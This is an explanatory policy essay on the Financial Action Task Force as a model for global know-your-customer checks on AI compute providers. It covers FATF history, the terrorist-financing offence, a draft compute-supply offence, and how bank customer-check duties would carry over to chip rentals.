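# The Financial Action Task Force as a model for worldwide checks on who buys AI computing power

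## What the FATF is and why anyone would check who buys compute

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets the global standard for combating money laundering (passing off the proceeds of crime as lawful income), terrorist financing, and proliferation financing (providing money or assets for weapons of mass destruction in breach of law or sanctions). The standard consists of 40 Recommendations. They are not backed by a treaty, and the FATF cannot fine a government or prosecute a bank. On its website, the FATF describes itself as a standard-setter and assessor that does not investigate and cannot seize funds. It also says that over 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules.

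That combination of weak powers and wide reach has interested people who work on artificial intelligence. Advanced AI models need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, and most developers rent it. Researchers have proposed that the businesses renting it out should check their customers much as banks do. These checks do little good in one country alone, and the FATF has spent more than three decades spreading customer checks in finance from country to country.

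### From drug money to weapons programmes

The G7, the group of large industrial democracies, created the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989. The immediate worry was money from cocaine and heroin. The United Nations estimated the proceeds of drug trafficking at 300 billion dollars for 1987. Some countries had laws against laundering but many had none, so the money disappeared into the financial system as soon as it crossed a border, according to the FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). The legal scholar Sara De Vido, in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), traces the FATF's founding to one very short paragraph in the summit's economic declaration. It began with 16 members: the summit participants (seven countries and the European Commission) and eight other countries with relevant experience, including Switzerland and Luxembourg.

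Within a year the members had agreed on the first 40 Recommendations. States were to criminalize the laundering of drug money and require financial institutions to identify their customers, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2012* (2012). The FATF began monitoring its own members in 1991, first by asking them to report on themselves. That September, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to be examined by experts from other members. The Recommendations did not make reporting suspicious transactions mandatory until 1996, according to the FATF's history, though 19 members already required it of their banks in 1994.

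The FATF's remit then widened twice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it added eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, and later a ninth. In 2012 it merged them into a single list of 40 recommendations and added proliferation financing, with Iran and North Korea in mind. The FATF worked under a series of fixed-term mandates until April 2019, when ministers gave it an open-ended one.

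### Who decides

The FATF now lists 38 countries and jurisdictions as members, along with two organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Members include the United States, China, India, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Russia is still on the list, but the FATF suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

Most of the 200-odd committed jurisdictions are not FATF members. They committed through nine regional bodies, which apply the same standard. Eight of these cover Asia and the Pacific, the Caribbean, Eurasia, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and three parts of sub-Saharan Africa. The ninth, MONEYVAL, belongs to the Council of Europe. Some states belong to both the FATF and regional bodies, which is why the FATF and two regional bodies evaluated the United States jointly in 2026.

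Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), the plenary, a meeting of FATF members held at least three times a year, makes the decisions. Regional bodies may attend, even in closed session, but they are not part of the plenary. A non-member such as Nigeria therefore commits to rules that other governments adopt. The FATF has made some effort to include non-members, and Jamaica and Nigeria represented themselves as guests at the June 2026 plenary (FATF, 2026).

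The plenary decides by consensus, so a few determined members can stop a measure. In October 2024 Ukraine proposed putting Russia on the black list, the FATF's list of jurisdictions subject to a call for action. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected the idea, according to a wire report carried by the trade news site AML Intelligence. One source described the proposal as "postponed to gather more evidence".

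The FATF's permanent secretariat is small. It had three full-time employees at the start and about 50 by 2019, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives it offices at its Paris headquarters. Member governments pay for the secretariat and lend it officials. Their own experts do most of the substantive work, writing the papers and examining other countries. A typical meeting week in 2019 brought together some 700 officials, who worked through an average of 180 papers in seven days.

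### How rules without a treaty came to bind

The FATF's founding documents are not legally binding, and its mandate is explicitly "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". In the same mandate, however, each member jurisdiction commits to implementing the Recommendations fully and undergoing evaluations that the FATF will publish. These commitments are political, and breaking one has political consequences. De Vido, writing about the similar 2012 mandate, places the FATF among "soft organizations", noting that it has no binding constitution and issues only recommendations, but that its compliance system has had a concrete effect on its members' legislation.

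In resolution 1617, the United Nations Security Council lent the FATF's rules some of its authority but did not order states to follow them. The text, published in *Security Council Extends Sanctions Against Al-Qaida, Taliban* (2005), "strongly urges" states to implement the FATF's Recommendations in its seventh paragraph. The Council used binding language in the first paragraph, where it "decides" that all states shall freeze the assets of Al-Qaida and the Taliban.

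In March 2019 the Council went further on one point, the funding of terrorists. The United Nations reported in *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution* (2019) that resolution 2462 requires all states to make it possible to prosecute such funding as a serious crime. The FATF (2019) noted that this is in line with its Recommendation 5 (R.5), and said the Council had never before taken an existing FATF standard into international law. The Council again only urged states to implement the Recommendations as a whole.

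Banks are bound by the law of the country where they operate, and the FATF can point to many changes in national laws. By 1993 nearly all its members had made laundering drug proceeds a crime, and the rest were doing so. In 2015 it examined the terrorist-financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, and 96 countries then passed legislation to fix the faults. Both claims come from the FATF's own anniversary history, so they call for some caution. There were also terrorist attacks in Paris and many other cities in 2015, and some parliaments would probably have acted without the review. Still, 96 is a large number for a body that cannot compel anyone, and the new laws addressed the specific deficiencies the review had looked for.

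These parts form a cycle. The plenary adopts or amends a Recommendation, and governments write it into national law. Much of that law applies to gatekeepers, the private businesses, such as banks, that illicit activity has to pass through, and requires them to check customers and report suspicion. Experts from other states later carry out a mutual evaluation, rating whether the required laws exist (technical compliance) and whether they produce results (effectiveness). The FATF can put a jurisdiction with serious gaps on the grey list, for increased monitoring, or on the black list. The June 2026 plenary covered nearly all of these steps in three days. It amended R.6 to protect humanitarian aid from sanctions, adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye, put Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq on the grey list, and took Algeria and Namibia off it. National regulators then inform the private sector.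 When the grey list changed again in October, the United States Treasury's financial-crime bureau notified American financial institutions and advised them to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their own policies, as Newsroom America reported in *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

### Compute, and who rents it

Compute is the processing power of specialised chips. Most of these chips descend from graphics processors, so people in the industry still call them GPUs. They suit AI because training a model takes a vast number of simple multiplications and additions, and a GPU does thousands of them at once. A data centre houses the chips in racks, together with the electricity supply, the cooling and the fast connections that let them work together on one job.

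Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If 1,000 chips each perform a million billion operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Real installations run well below their top speed, so the same job would take longer. Compute providers, the cloud companies and data-centre operators that rent out compute, bill by the chip-hour. They can convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into an estimate of the operations performed, without looking at the customer's data.

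Most developers rent computing power because few can afford a data centre. The customer connects over the internet, uploads data and code, runs the job and downloads the finished model, while the chips stay where they are. Customers can also bring the data in person. In 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry was checking a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on servers there and take the models home (Fortune, 2025).

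The case for checking who buys compute draws heavily on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). At the time, cloud companies in the United States had no duty to verify who was renting advanced chips from them. Egan and Heim feared that hostile militaries could exploit this gap. They also worried about models that could help non-experts design biological weapons or could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Building such models would take a great deal of compute, so its suppliers would be able to notice.

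They saw rented compute as easier to control than chips sold outright. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government cannot recall it or control how it is used, whereas a provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a job. They took their method from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks to identify a customer, verify the identity and understand the purpose of the business.

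### Renting next door

The weak point of any such scheme is geography. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most capable AI chips to China, but those controls attached to the chip and generally left the computing alone. The law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), explained the reasoning as the law stood in July 2026. The statute covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, and a customer who logs in from Shanghai to a machine in Malaysia has not moved any item. Some forms of support by Americans could still need a licence. Otherwise data centres in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East were free to rent out chips that they could not have shipped to the same customer, and a line of business grew up around doing so. (The United States issued a rule on rented compute in November 2026.)

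In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, planned to use this route on a large scale. It was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to deploy about 500 Nvidia computing systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total. These chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which the US government was keeping out of China. The hardware would probably cost more than 2.5 billion dollars, about 25 times the value of what Aolani was then running. ByteDance wanted the capacity for research outside China and for its customers around the world. The report did not suggest any prohibited use, and the case matters here only because it shows that the route was open.

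Malaysia introduced a licensing requirement for high-performance American chips in 2025, after smuggling cases came to light, according to The Decoder, a German technology site. Suppose it had also required Aolani to investigate its customers and turn some of them away. ByteDance could still have looked to Indonesia, where it was also discussing further capacity. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had already gained the use of 2,300 Blackwell chips through a firm in Jakarta, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. PC Gamer described that arrangement as consistent with the American rules of the time.

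It makes little difference to someone training a model whether the chips are in Malaysia or Indonesia. If Malaysian providers refuse a customer, that customer can rent in Indonesia, and the main effect of Malaysia's strictness is that Malaysian firms lose the contract. Governments can foresee this, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act first. Drug money posed much the same problem in the 1980s, when a country could police its own banks but the proceeds could move to a country with looser rules.

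Egan and Heim accepted that an American scheme would need consistent international standards to stay effective. How states would come to adopt such standards, and whether a body like the FATF could bring that about, remains an open question. That body would have to get states to adopt both a KYC duty on compute providers and a compute-supply offence, a proposed crime of knowingly providing compute for prohibited AI activity or to a prohibited person. China, Malaysia and Indonesia, the three countries in the ByteDance case, are all FATF members and have already promised one another to make their banks check customers.

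## The crimes states must enact, and a compute-supply offence drawn from them

The same three governments have also promised to make certain conduct a crime, and customer checks depend on that promise. When a bank finds that a customer is raising money for a terrorist group, it reports this to authorities, who can investigate it as an offence. A compute provider, by contrast, may find that a customer's AI project is alarming but breaks no law.

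The FATF requires states to criminalize money laundering (R.3), which concerns where money came from, and terrorist financing (R.5), which concerns where it is going. Terrorist financing can involve lawfully obtained money, such as a salary or a collection among friends. R.5 is the better model for compute because renting out chips is also lawful in itself, and any harm comes from what the customer does with them.

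### How R.5 defines the crime

R.5 takes its core from Article 2 of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999). Under that article, a person commits an offence by "unlawfully and wilfully" providing or collecting funds, by any means, directly or indirectly, intending or knowing that they will be used for terrorist acts. A money changer who does not support the cause but knows what the transfer will pay for is therefore as guilty as the donor. A collector who has raised the money but not yet passed it on is equally guilty.

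The treaty offence concerns terrorist acts. Under R.5, states must also punish anyone who knowingly funds a terrorist organisation or an individual terrorist, even if the money is not linked to a particular act, so paying a bomb-maker's rent can be a crime. The FATF acknowledges in its *Guidance on Criminalising Terrorist Financing* that R.5 requires more of states than international law does.

The prosecution does not have to show that an attack took place or that anyone spent the money on one, a rule already found in Article 2(3) of the Convention. Without it, the police would have to wait for an attack before they could act.

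Financiers seldom write down their intentions, so R.5's interpretive note, the FATF's binding explanation of the Recommendation, requires states to let courts infer intent and knowledge from objective facts. False names, coded messages and a transfer split into many small ones could all count as evidence. The rule does not lower the standard, so a person who was merely careless has not committed the crime R.5 describes.

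States must also punish attempts, accomplices, people who organise or direct others, and people who knowingly contribute to a group's plan. Their ordinary law of aiding and abetting is not enough, because in many legal systems a person can be an accomplice only if someone commits the main crime, and here that may never happen.

Under Article 5 of the United Nations convention, a company is also liable when someone who manages or controls it commits the offence in that role. The company's liability may be criminal, civil or administrative, and the individual remains liable as well. R.5 is stricter, allowing civil or administrative liability only where a country's fundamental legal principles rule out prosecuting a company. Penalties for both people and companies must be proportionate and severe enough to deter.

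Putting these requirements into national law takes time. The FATF added Iraq to its grey list in June 2026 partly because the country's terrorist-financing offence still fell short of the standard, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF*. The FATF also wanted Iraq to show more effective investigations and prosecutions.

### Whether compute counts as funds

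A state with a good R.5 law may already be able to prosecute someone who rents chips to terrorists, depending on what "funds" means. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, interpreted the word in January 2024. Ukraine had sued Russia in 2017 over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine, including the groups it blamed for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The Convention defines funds as "assets of every kind", tangible or intangible, which seems broad enough to include a missile launcher.

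The Court disagreed. It read "funds" as resources provided or collected for their monetary and financial value, which excludes the means of committing terrorism, such as weapons and training camps, as International Law Blog's *Narrow Interpretation of the Term Funds by the Judgement of 31 January* (2024) explains. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the ruling badly damaged Ukraine's case, which centred on the Kremlin's support for the self-proclaimed republics of Donetsk and Luhansk. Several judges thought the reading too narrow. Unnikrishnan's *Summary Notes* (2025), a digest of the year's international cases, lists Pocar, Bhandari and Charlesworth among the critics and Tomka as a supporter.

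On this reading, compute used to design a weapon probably does not count as funds, since providing it is more like providing a training camp than giving money. The same chips might count as funds if a group used them to mine cryptocurrency.

The FATF's own wording is wider. In October 2016 it replaced "funds" with "funds or other assets" throughout the interpretive note to R.5, according to the amendment history published with the Recommendations (FATF, 2012). It also added oil, other natural resources and anything else that might be used to obtain funds. A state that followed this wording closely might be able to prosecute a compute provider, but the FATF did not write it with processing power in mind. A government that wants to punish the supply of compute would be unwise to count on its terrorist-financing law.

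### Freezing assets, and a crime the FATF does not require

The FATF also requires states to impose targeted financial sanctions, which freeze the assets of named persons and forbid anyone to make funds available to them. R.6 covers people and groups designated over terrorism by the Security Council or by a state acting under the Council's resolution 1373. R.7 covers those whom the Council has designated over weapons of mass destruction. In both cases states must freeze assets "without delay", which for a Security Council designation ideally means within hours.

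A bank freezes a customer's account when the customer's name is on the sanctions list. Unlike with a criminal charge, the bank does not need to know what the customer intends, and nobody has to prove anything at a trial.

The FATF does not require countries to criminalize proliferation financing, though writers on this subject often state that it does. Its Recommendations are current to June 2026, and their list of amendments contains no such requirement. When the FATF took up the subject in 2012, it asked only for targeted financial sanctions (R.7), as the British defence think tank RUSI recounts in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*. In October 2020 it amended R.1 to require countries, financial institutions and certain other businesses to identify how someone might breach or evade those sanctions, and to act to reduce that risk. RUSI welcomed the change but thought its scope too narrow.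 States must penalise businesses that fail to freeze assets as the sanctions require, but the penalty can be civil or administrative.

The mistake is understandable, because another body does require states to enact something close to a criminal offence. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which is binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, requires all states to adopt and enforce laws prohibiting any non-state actor from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and anyone who assists or finances such work. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the prohibition does not cover a government's own weapons laboratory. The Council can still put the laboratory on a sanctions list, which brings it under R.7.

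The resolution also requires export controls on weapons-related materials, equipment and technology, including checks on the end user and controls on services such as financing and transport. States may choose "criminal or civil penalties" for breaches. A government could argue that an advanced chip on its national control list counts as weapons-related equipment if the chip could help design a weapon. But these provisions apply to exports and shipments, so, like the American chip controls of 2022, they do not cover rented compute.

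Lists are apparently hard to apply. In June 2025 the FATF reported that only 16% of the jurisdictions it had assessed were effectively implementing targeted financial sanctions against proliferation financing, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *FATF report identifies vulnerabilities in counter proliferation financing* (2025). This poor result, 13 years after the duty entered the standard, is a reason to expect less from any list of forbidden compute customers.

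Freezing assets can also harm people it isn't meant to punish, including charities working where armed groups hold territory. The June 2026 amendment to R.6 exempts humanitarian aid and support for people's basic needs from the sanctions, whether it takes the form of money, goods or services. The FATF took this exemption from Security Council resolutions 2664 and 2761. It announced no matching change to R.5, so an aid worker who knowingly pays a terrorist group for safe passage still risks prosecution.

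The exemption's mention of goods and services suggests that the rule can block services, since they would not otherwise need exempting. It is therefore plausible that renting chips to someone on a United Nations list already breaches sanctions law in some countries, regardless of how the ICJ interpreted the word "funds" in the treaty.

### A draft compute-supply offence

Governments often start from a model text when they write laws of this kind. RUSI has published one for proliferation finance in *Countering Proliferation Finance*. The draft below is an illustrative model text for a compute-supply offence, following the elements of R.5. It is not the law of any country.

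1. A person commits an offence by wilfully providing compute, or procuring it for someone else, by any means, directly or indirectly, with the intention that it serve a prohibited AI activity or a prohibited person, or in the knowledge that it will.
2. Compute means chips above a set level of performance, and remote access to such chips, whether the supplier sells, rents, lends or gives them.
3. Schedule A describes the prohibited AI activities. Schedule B names the prohibited persons, and covers any company that they own or control.
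4. The prosecution need not prove that the customer finished a model or harmed anyone. Where the customer is a prohibited person, it need not prove what the compute was for.
5. A court may infer intention or knowledge from objective circumstances. A person who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it counts as knowing it.
6. A supplier who learns the truth during a contract commits the offence by continuing to supply, unless the authorities ask for the service to go on.
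7. It is also an offence to attempt any of this, to take part as an accomplice, to organise or direct others, or to contribute knowingly to a group that is doing it.
8. A company is liable when a person who manages or controls it commits the offence in that role. The person remains liable too.
9. Penalties must be proportionate to the gravity of the conduct and severe enough to deter.
10. The offence does not cover compute necessary for humanitarian assistance or basic human needs.

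Most of this is R.5 with "compute" replacing "funds" and "procuring" replacing "collecting". Two provisions are new. The second sentence of clause 5 covers suppliers who deliberately avoid finding out. Common-law courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as knowledge, but other legal systems set different limits, so a text meant for many countries has to address it explicitly. Clause 6 is included because a training run, unlike a bank transfer, can last for months, and the supplier can learn a good deal in that time.

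### Three suppliers

Suppose Schedule B names a laboratory. A trading company that the laboratory secretly controls rents 4,000 chips for 90 days, which comes to 8.64 million chip-hours.

If the provider's managing director knows who is behind the trading company, both the director and the provider are guilty. Emails in which the director calls the customer by the laboratory's name could show that knowledge. The prosecution does not have to establish what the laboratory trained. If the police arrive after the contract is signed but before the customer has its passwords, the charge is attempt.

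Now suppose that the director does not know, despite warning signs. The trading company is three weeks old, a third party in another country pays its bills, and nobody will say what the chips are for. The outcome depends on why the provider did not ask. A message from the director telling a colleague that it would be better not to know would probably be enough for a conviction under clause 5. If nobody read the warnings because one employee was handling 600 accounts, the provider was merely careless, which is not an offence under this draft or under R.5.

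R.5 sets only a minimum, so a legislature could go further and punish recklessness or even negligence. But small providers, facing prison for poor paperwork, would probably turn away anyone who looked foreign or unusual. A regulator can deal with careless providers less drastically by fining them for failing to check their customers.

Finally, suppose the laboratory's agents forge the ownership records and describe a believable project, and the provider checks everything it reasonably can. The provider has committed no offence, but the agents have, because they knowingly procured compute for a prohibited person. If a journalist exposes the arrangement on day 40 and the provider reads the article, from then on clause 6 requires the provider to stop or go to the authorities.

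All three cases become harder if the customer is not on any list and the crime depends on the activity. The prosecution then has to prove that the supplier knew the purpose of the job, which would have to be found in code and data that the supplier ordinarily does not look at. The supplier can work out only the size of the job from the bill, at most about 3 × 10^25 operations if each chip performs 10^15 a second. That is enough for a very large AI model, but the supplier cannot tell from the size whether the model writes advertisements or designs pathogens.

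Most convictions would probably come through Schedule B. The exception would be an activity that Schedule A defines by size alone, such as training above a set number of operations without a licence.

### What would go in the schedules

The problem with the draft is that both schedules are empty. The negotiators of the 1999 Convention had much more to work with. Article 2 makes it a crime to finance any offence defined in nine earlier treaties, listed in an annex, on hijacking, hostage-taking, terrorist bombings and similar acts. It also covers financing any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. A state that had not joined one of the nine treaties could declare that treaty excluded from its own obligations under the Convention. States could take the names from the Security Council's sanctions lists.

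No treaty defines a prohibited AI activity in this way, and no international body keeps a list of people barred from having compute. The United States has its own export control lists, but China is very unlikely to adopt lists that name Chinese companies. The Security Council could not easily supply a common list either, since China and the United States can each veto its decisions.

Governments disagree more fundamentally about compute than about terrorism. They never fully agreed on what terrorism is, yet the crime of financing it spread, which gives some support to the idea that a compute-supply offence could spread too. Ukraine and Russia had both joined the Convention, and they still ended up in court over who was financing whom. But such disputes concern particular armed groups and wars, and almost every government would call hijacking an airliner a crime. There is no similar agreement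 on compute, because the access Washington most wants to prevent, by Chinese developers to the best American chips, is ordinary business to Beijing.

There is a little overlap, though. Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to prohibit assisting a non-state actor who is developing a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Knowingly renting such an actor the chips to do it looks like assistance in the ordinary sense. Schedule A could therefore begin with that, and with the terrorist acts in the 1999 Convention. Schedule B could begin with the names on the United Nations lists under R.6 and R.7. China, Malaysia, Indonesia and the United States have all accepted the underlying prohibitions, so they would only have to state how those prohibitions apply to a new kind of supplier.

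Such an offence would be narrow. It would cover a sect trying to design a virus, or a front company for a listed North Korean weapons programme, but not ByteDance's plans in Malaysia or a well-funded company training a dangerous model with its own government's approval. People who worry mainly about the last two cases would gain little from it, except perhaps a legal basis for customer checks.

The history of terrorist-financing rules suggests that the wider prohibition would have to come from outside the FATF. The FATF's terrorist-financing standards followed the treaty. When the FATF extended R.5 in October 2015 to cover paying for foreign fighters' travel, it was incorporating Security Council resolution 2178, and the humanitarian exemption also came from the Council. The FATF has widened prohibitions, as it did for money given to terrorist organisations, and has been good at getting them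 into national law, but in R.5 to R.7 it always started from something states had already agreed to forbid.

### Suspects and evidence abroad

The gap matters most when a case crosses a border, as compute cases usually will. Extradition normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime both in the state seeking the suspect and in the state where the suspect is. Mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another, is somewhat more flexible. Under R.37, states should help even where only one of them treats the conduct as a crime, so long as the help involves no coercion. That allows a voluntary interview, but generally not searching a data centre or seizing its records.

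For terrorist financing, the United Nations convention removes most of the obstacles to extradition and legal assistance. Every party must make the conduct a crime, which satisfies the requirement of dual criminality. Article 11 adds the offence to the parties' existing extradition treaties and lets a state use the convention as the legal basis for extradition where it has no treaty with the other state. Under Article 12, parties owe one another "the greatest measure of assistance" and cannot refuse it on grounds of bank secrecy. Article 14 bars them from treating the offence as political, although Article 15 still lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is a cover for persecution. A state that finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite must submit the case to its own prosecutors.

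States can still be slow to help each other. In Ukraine's case the Court found that Russia had broken its duty to investigate, which takes little evidence to trigger, as the Library of Congress explains in *International Court of Justice Issues Decision in Terrorism Financing and Racial Discrimination* (2024). Russia had received three diplomatic notes with detailed allegations and almost a year later had not identified several of the people named, according to Unnikrishnan. But the Court found no breach of the duty to prosecute or extradite, because Ukraine's information did not give reasonable grounds for suspicion and Ukraine had never asked for anyone's extradition. It also found no breach of the duty to assist, because Ukraine's requests concerned conduct outside Article 12. Judge Donoghue objected that Russia should at least have given a reasonable explanation for refusing. Seven years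 after filing its case, Ukraine obtained an order that Russia investigate, but none of the compensation it had sought under this treaty.

No such treaty covers compute. If the United States enacted the draft offence and Indonesia did not, American prosecutors could charge a manager in Jakarta who knowingly rented chips to the laboratory on the American list, provided their law reached that far. But they normally could not have the manager extradited, and Indonesian police would have no crime to justify a search for the server logs.

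Passing the same text in both countries would not be enough either. Whether a particular rental is a crime depends on the schedules, and a court in the requested state will look at its own. If Malaysia and Indonesia copied the draft word for word but put different names in Schedule B, they could not extradite someone to each other for supplying a customer that only one of them had listed.

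## Customer checks by banks and by compute providers

Few suppliers can be convicted of knowingly supplying a prohibited customer if they never learn who their customers are. In finance, the FATF addresses this by requiring banks to find out who theirs are. Recommendation 10 covers how a bank gets to know a customer, Recommendation 11 covers the records it keeps, and Recommendation 20 covers when it must report to the authorities.

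### A new customer at the bank

Suppose that Ridgeway Analytics, a fictional three-month-old company, asks a bank in Kuala Lumpur for an account. The bank first establishes that the company exists. It collects the company's name, legal form, registered address, proof of incorporation, governing rules and the names of its senior managers, then checks these against an independent source, such as the national companies register. It also identifies the person opening the account and confirms that this person is authorized to act for the company.

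Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. A local director holds 30% of Ridgeway, and a holding company in the British Virgin Islands holds the other 70%. A company cannot be a beneficial owner, so the bank has to identify the holding company's shareholders. There are two, with 80% and 20%, which gives them 56% and 14% of Ridgeway. Many countries set the threshold at 25%, which makes the larger shareholder and the director beneficial owners. If the bank doubts that these two actually control the company, it must look for someone who controls it by other means, such as a loan agreement or a family tie. It may record a senior manager instead only if it finds nobody.

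The bank also has to understand what the account is for. Ridgeway says it sells translation software to small businesses and expects to take in about 200,000 dollars a month. The bank can do little to test that answer now, but the answer will be useful later.

The bank then rates the risk. Ridgeway's short history and offshore holding company would raise its rating, and the bank might ask where the owners got their money, require a senior manager's approval and watch the account more closely. The bank also compares the names of the company, its owners and its directors with the sanctions lists, and repeats the check when the lists change. If the bank can't complete the checks, it must turn Ridgeway away and consider reporting it.

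Five months later, Ridgeway receives 3 million dollars from three scrap-metal dealers and sends it to a foreign account the same day. The bank's software flags the payments because they do not fit what Ridgeway said about its business. An analyst asks Ridgeway for invoices, and the ones it sends describe no recognisable product.

The bank must now promptly send a suspicious-transaction report to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that receives and analyses such reports. Under R.20 the bank need only suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the money comes from crime or is linked to terrorist financing. The duty also covers attempted transactions of any size. Under R.21 the law must protect staff who report in good faith and forbid them to tell the customer. If the money has gone abroad, the unit can ask its counterparts for help. The Egmont Group, their international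 network, had 166 member units when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023.

R.11 requires banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, and customer files for at least five years after the relationship ends. The transaction records must be detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct individual payments. Complying with customer-check rules costs money, and some banks have responded by turning away whole classes of customer.

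### Lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents

Someone formed Ridgeway before it approached the bank, and someone else probably formed its holding company. These people may have been the only ones to deal directly with whoever was behind it. R.22 therefore extends customer checks and record keeping to company-formation agents, who set up companies for clients and often supply directors and an address. It also covers lawyers, notaries and accountants, but only for certain work, such as buying property, managing a client's money or creating and running companies. Casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones have duties too.

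R.23 requires these businesses to report suspicious transactions, much as banks do. Lawyers do not have to report what they learn under professional secrecy, for example while defending a client in court.

The businesses that check customers must also be supervised. Under R.26, a public supervisor must license or register financial institutions, keep criminals from owning or managing them, and inspect them most closely where the risk is greatest. The supervisor for banks is often the central bank. R.28 requires casinos to hold a licence, but lets a state leave lawyers and accountants to a self-regulatory body, such as a bar association, if that body can monitor and punish its members. A weakness of self-regulation is that the members fund the body that disciplines them.

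### An experiment with invented customers

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested company-formation providers by posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their own names out of it. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 providers in 182 countries.

The researchers assigned versions of the email at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the basic version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, the consultant came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement, and in a third, the consultant's background suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rules, and others offered extra money for ignoring them. The researchers recorded whether the provider asked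 for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport.

In 48% of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers estimated that a customer would have to approach about 25 providers in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in poorer countries and 8 in rich ones. Tax havens had faced years of outside pressure over their secrecy. The United States, which had done much to create the standard, had not applied it to its own formation agents, and the FATF rated it non-compliant with R.22 and R.23 in 2016.

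These figures are shares of the replies, and some of the many providers who never answered may have been refusing. The researchers did not complete any purchases, so a provider that had not yet asked for a passport might have done so before the sale. The experiment is also more than a decade old. But it measured what businesses did when they thought a real customer was writing, which is better evidence than a list of countries with the right law.

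The providers were not very sensitive to risk, although they replied less often to emails that seemed to come from a terrorist financier. Telling them about the rules made no detectable difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering a premium made them less likely to ask for identification.

Actual penalties may do more to make banks comply. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and regulators did not enforce them. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston 500,000 dollars, and both banks' reports and customers' efforts to avoid being reported rose sharply.

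### The same customer rents chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents customer checks for compute as a natural extension of their success in finance. Given the shell-company experiment, this seems to overstate their success. Finance has a well-understood procedure for checking customers, which works where somebody enforces it.

Suppose Ridgeway now wants to rent chips. Under the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, the provider would not check Ridgeway until its total use approached a threshold, measured in operations. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023, and reviewing the figure regularly. Only a handful of models would have reached that level.

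A provider may not know in advance how much a customer will use, so it would keep a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If Ridgeway reached the threshold before the provider had finished its checks, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare, because anyone who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team first.

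The checks closely follow the banking pattern, including the 25% test for beneficial owners, but reporting differs. A bank reports a customer when it becomes suspicious, whereas a compute provider would report any customer who matches a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile might include a place on an American sanctions or export list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or an order far larger than leading models normally need. This partly makes up for the lack of an agreed compute crime, since the provider does not have to decide what counts as wrongdoing. But a customer who knows the profile can try to avoid matching it.

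*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what compute providers can see, drawing on published privacy policies, technical research and interviews with six commercial providers. The last column of the table below relies mainly on its findings.

| Bank's duty | What carries over to compute | What the provider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Nearly everything | Company papers, payment details, internet addresses and devices, though customers can falsify much of this |
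| Find the beneficial owner | The whole duty, including its weakness against shell companies | Whatever the customer, a public register or a hired investigator discloses |
| Understand the purpose | A declaration that the provider can only partly test | The number and type of chips and how they are connected |
| Rate the risk | The method, with new factors such as the size of the order | The contract, the source of payment and past use |
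| Screen names against lists | The whole duty, once governments supply a list | The names of the customer, its owners and its managers |
| Monitor activity | The quantity of use, and partly its type | Chip-hours, power draw and traffic between machines |
| Keep records | Nearly everything | Bills and usage logs, which providers already keep |
| Report suspicion | Little, without a defined offence or profile and an authority to receive reports | Mismatches between declared and actual use |

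The hardest duties to transfer are understanding a customer's purpose and monitoring its activity. Suppose Ridgeway tells the provider it will run a finished translation model for its customers, which is called inference, but instead trains a new one. The provider has a fair chance of noticing, because large training runs use tens of thousands of chips at a steady load. The machines also exchange data with each other in regular patterns and have little traffic with the internet. Many providers already measure these things to keep their services running well.

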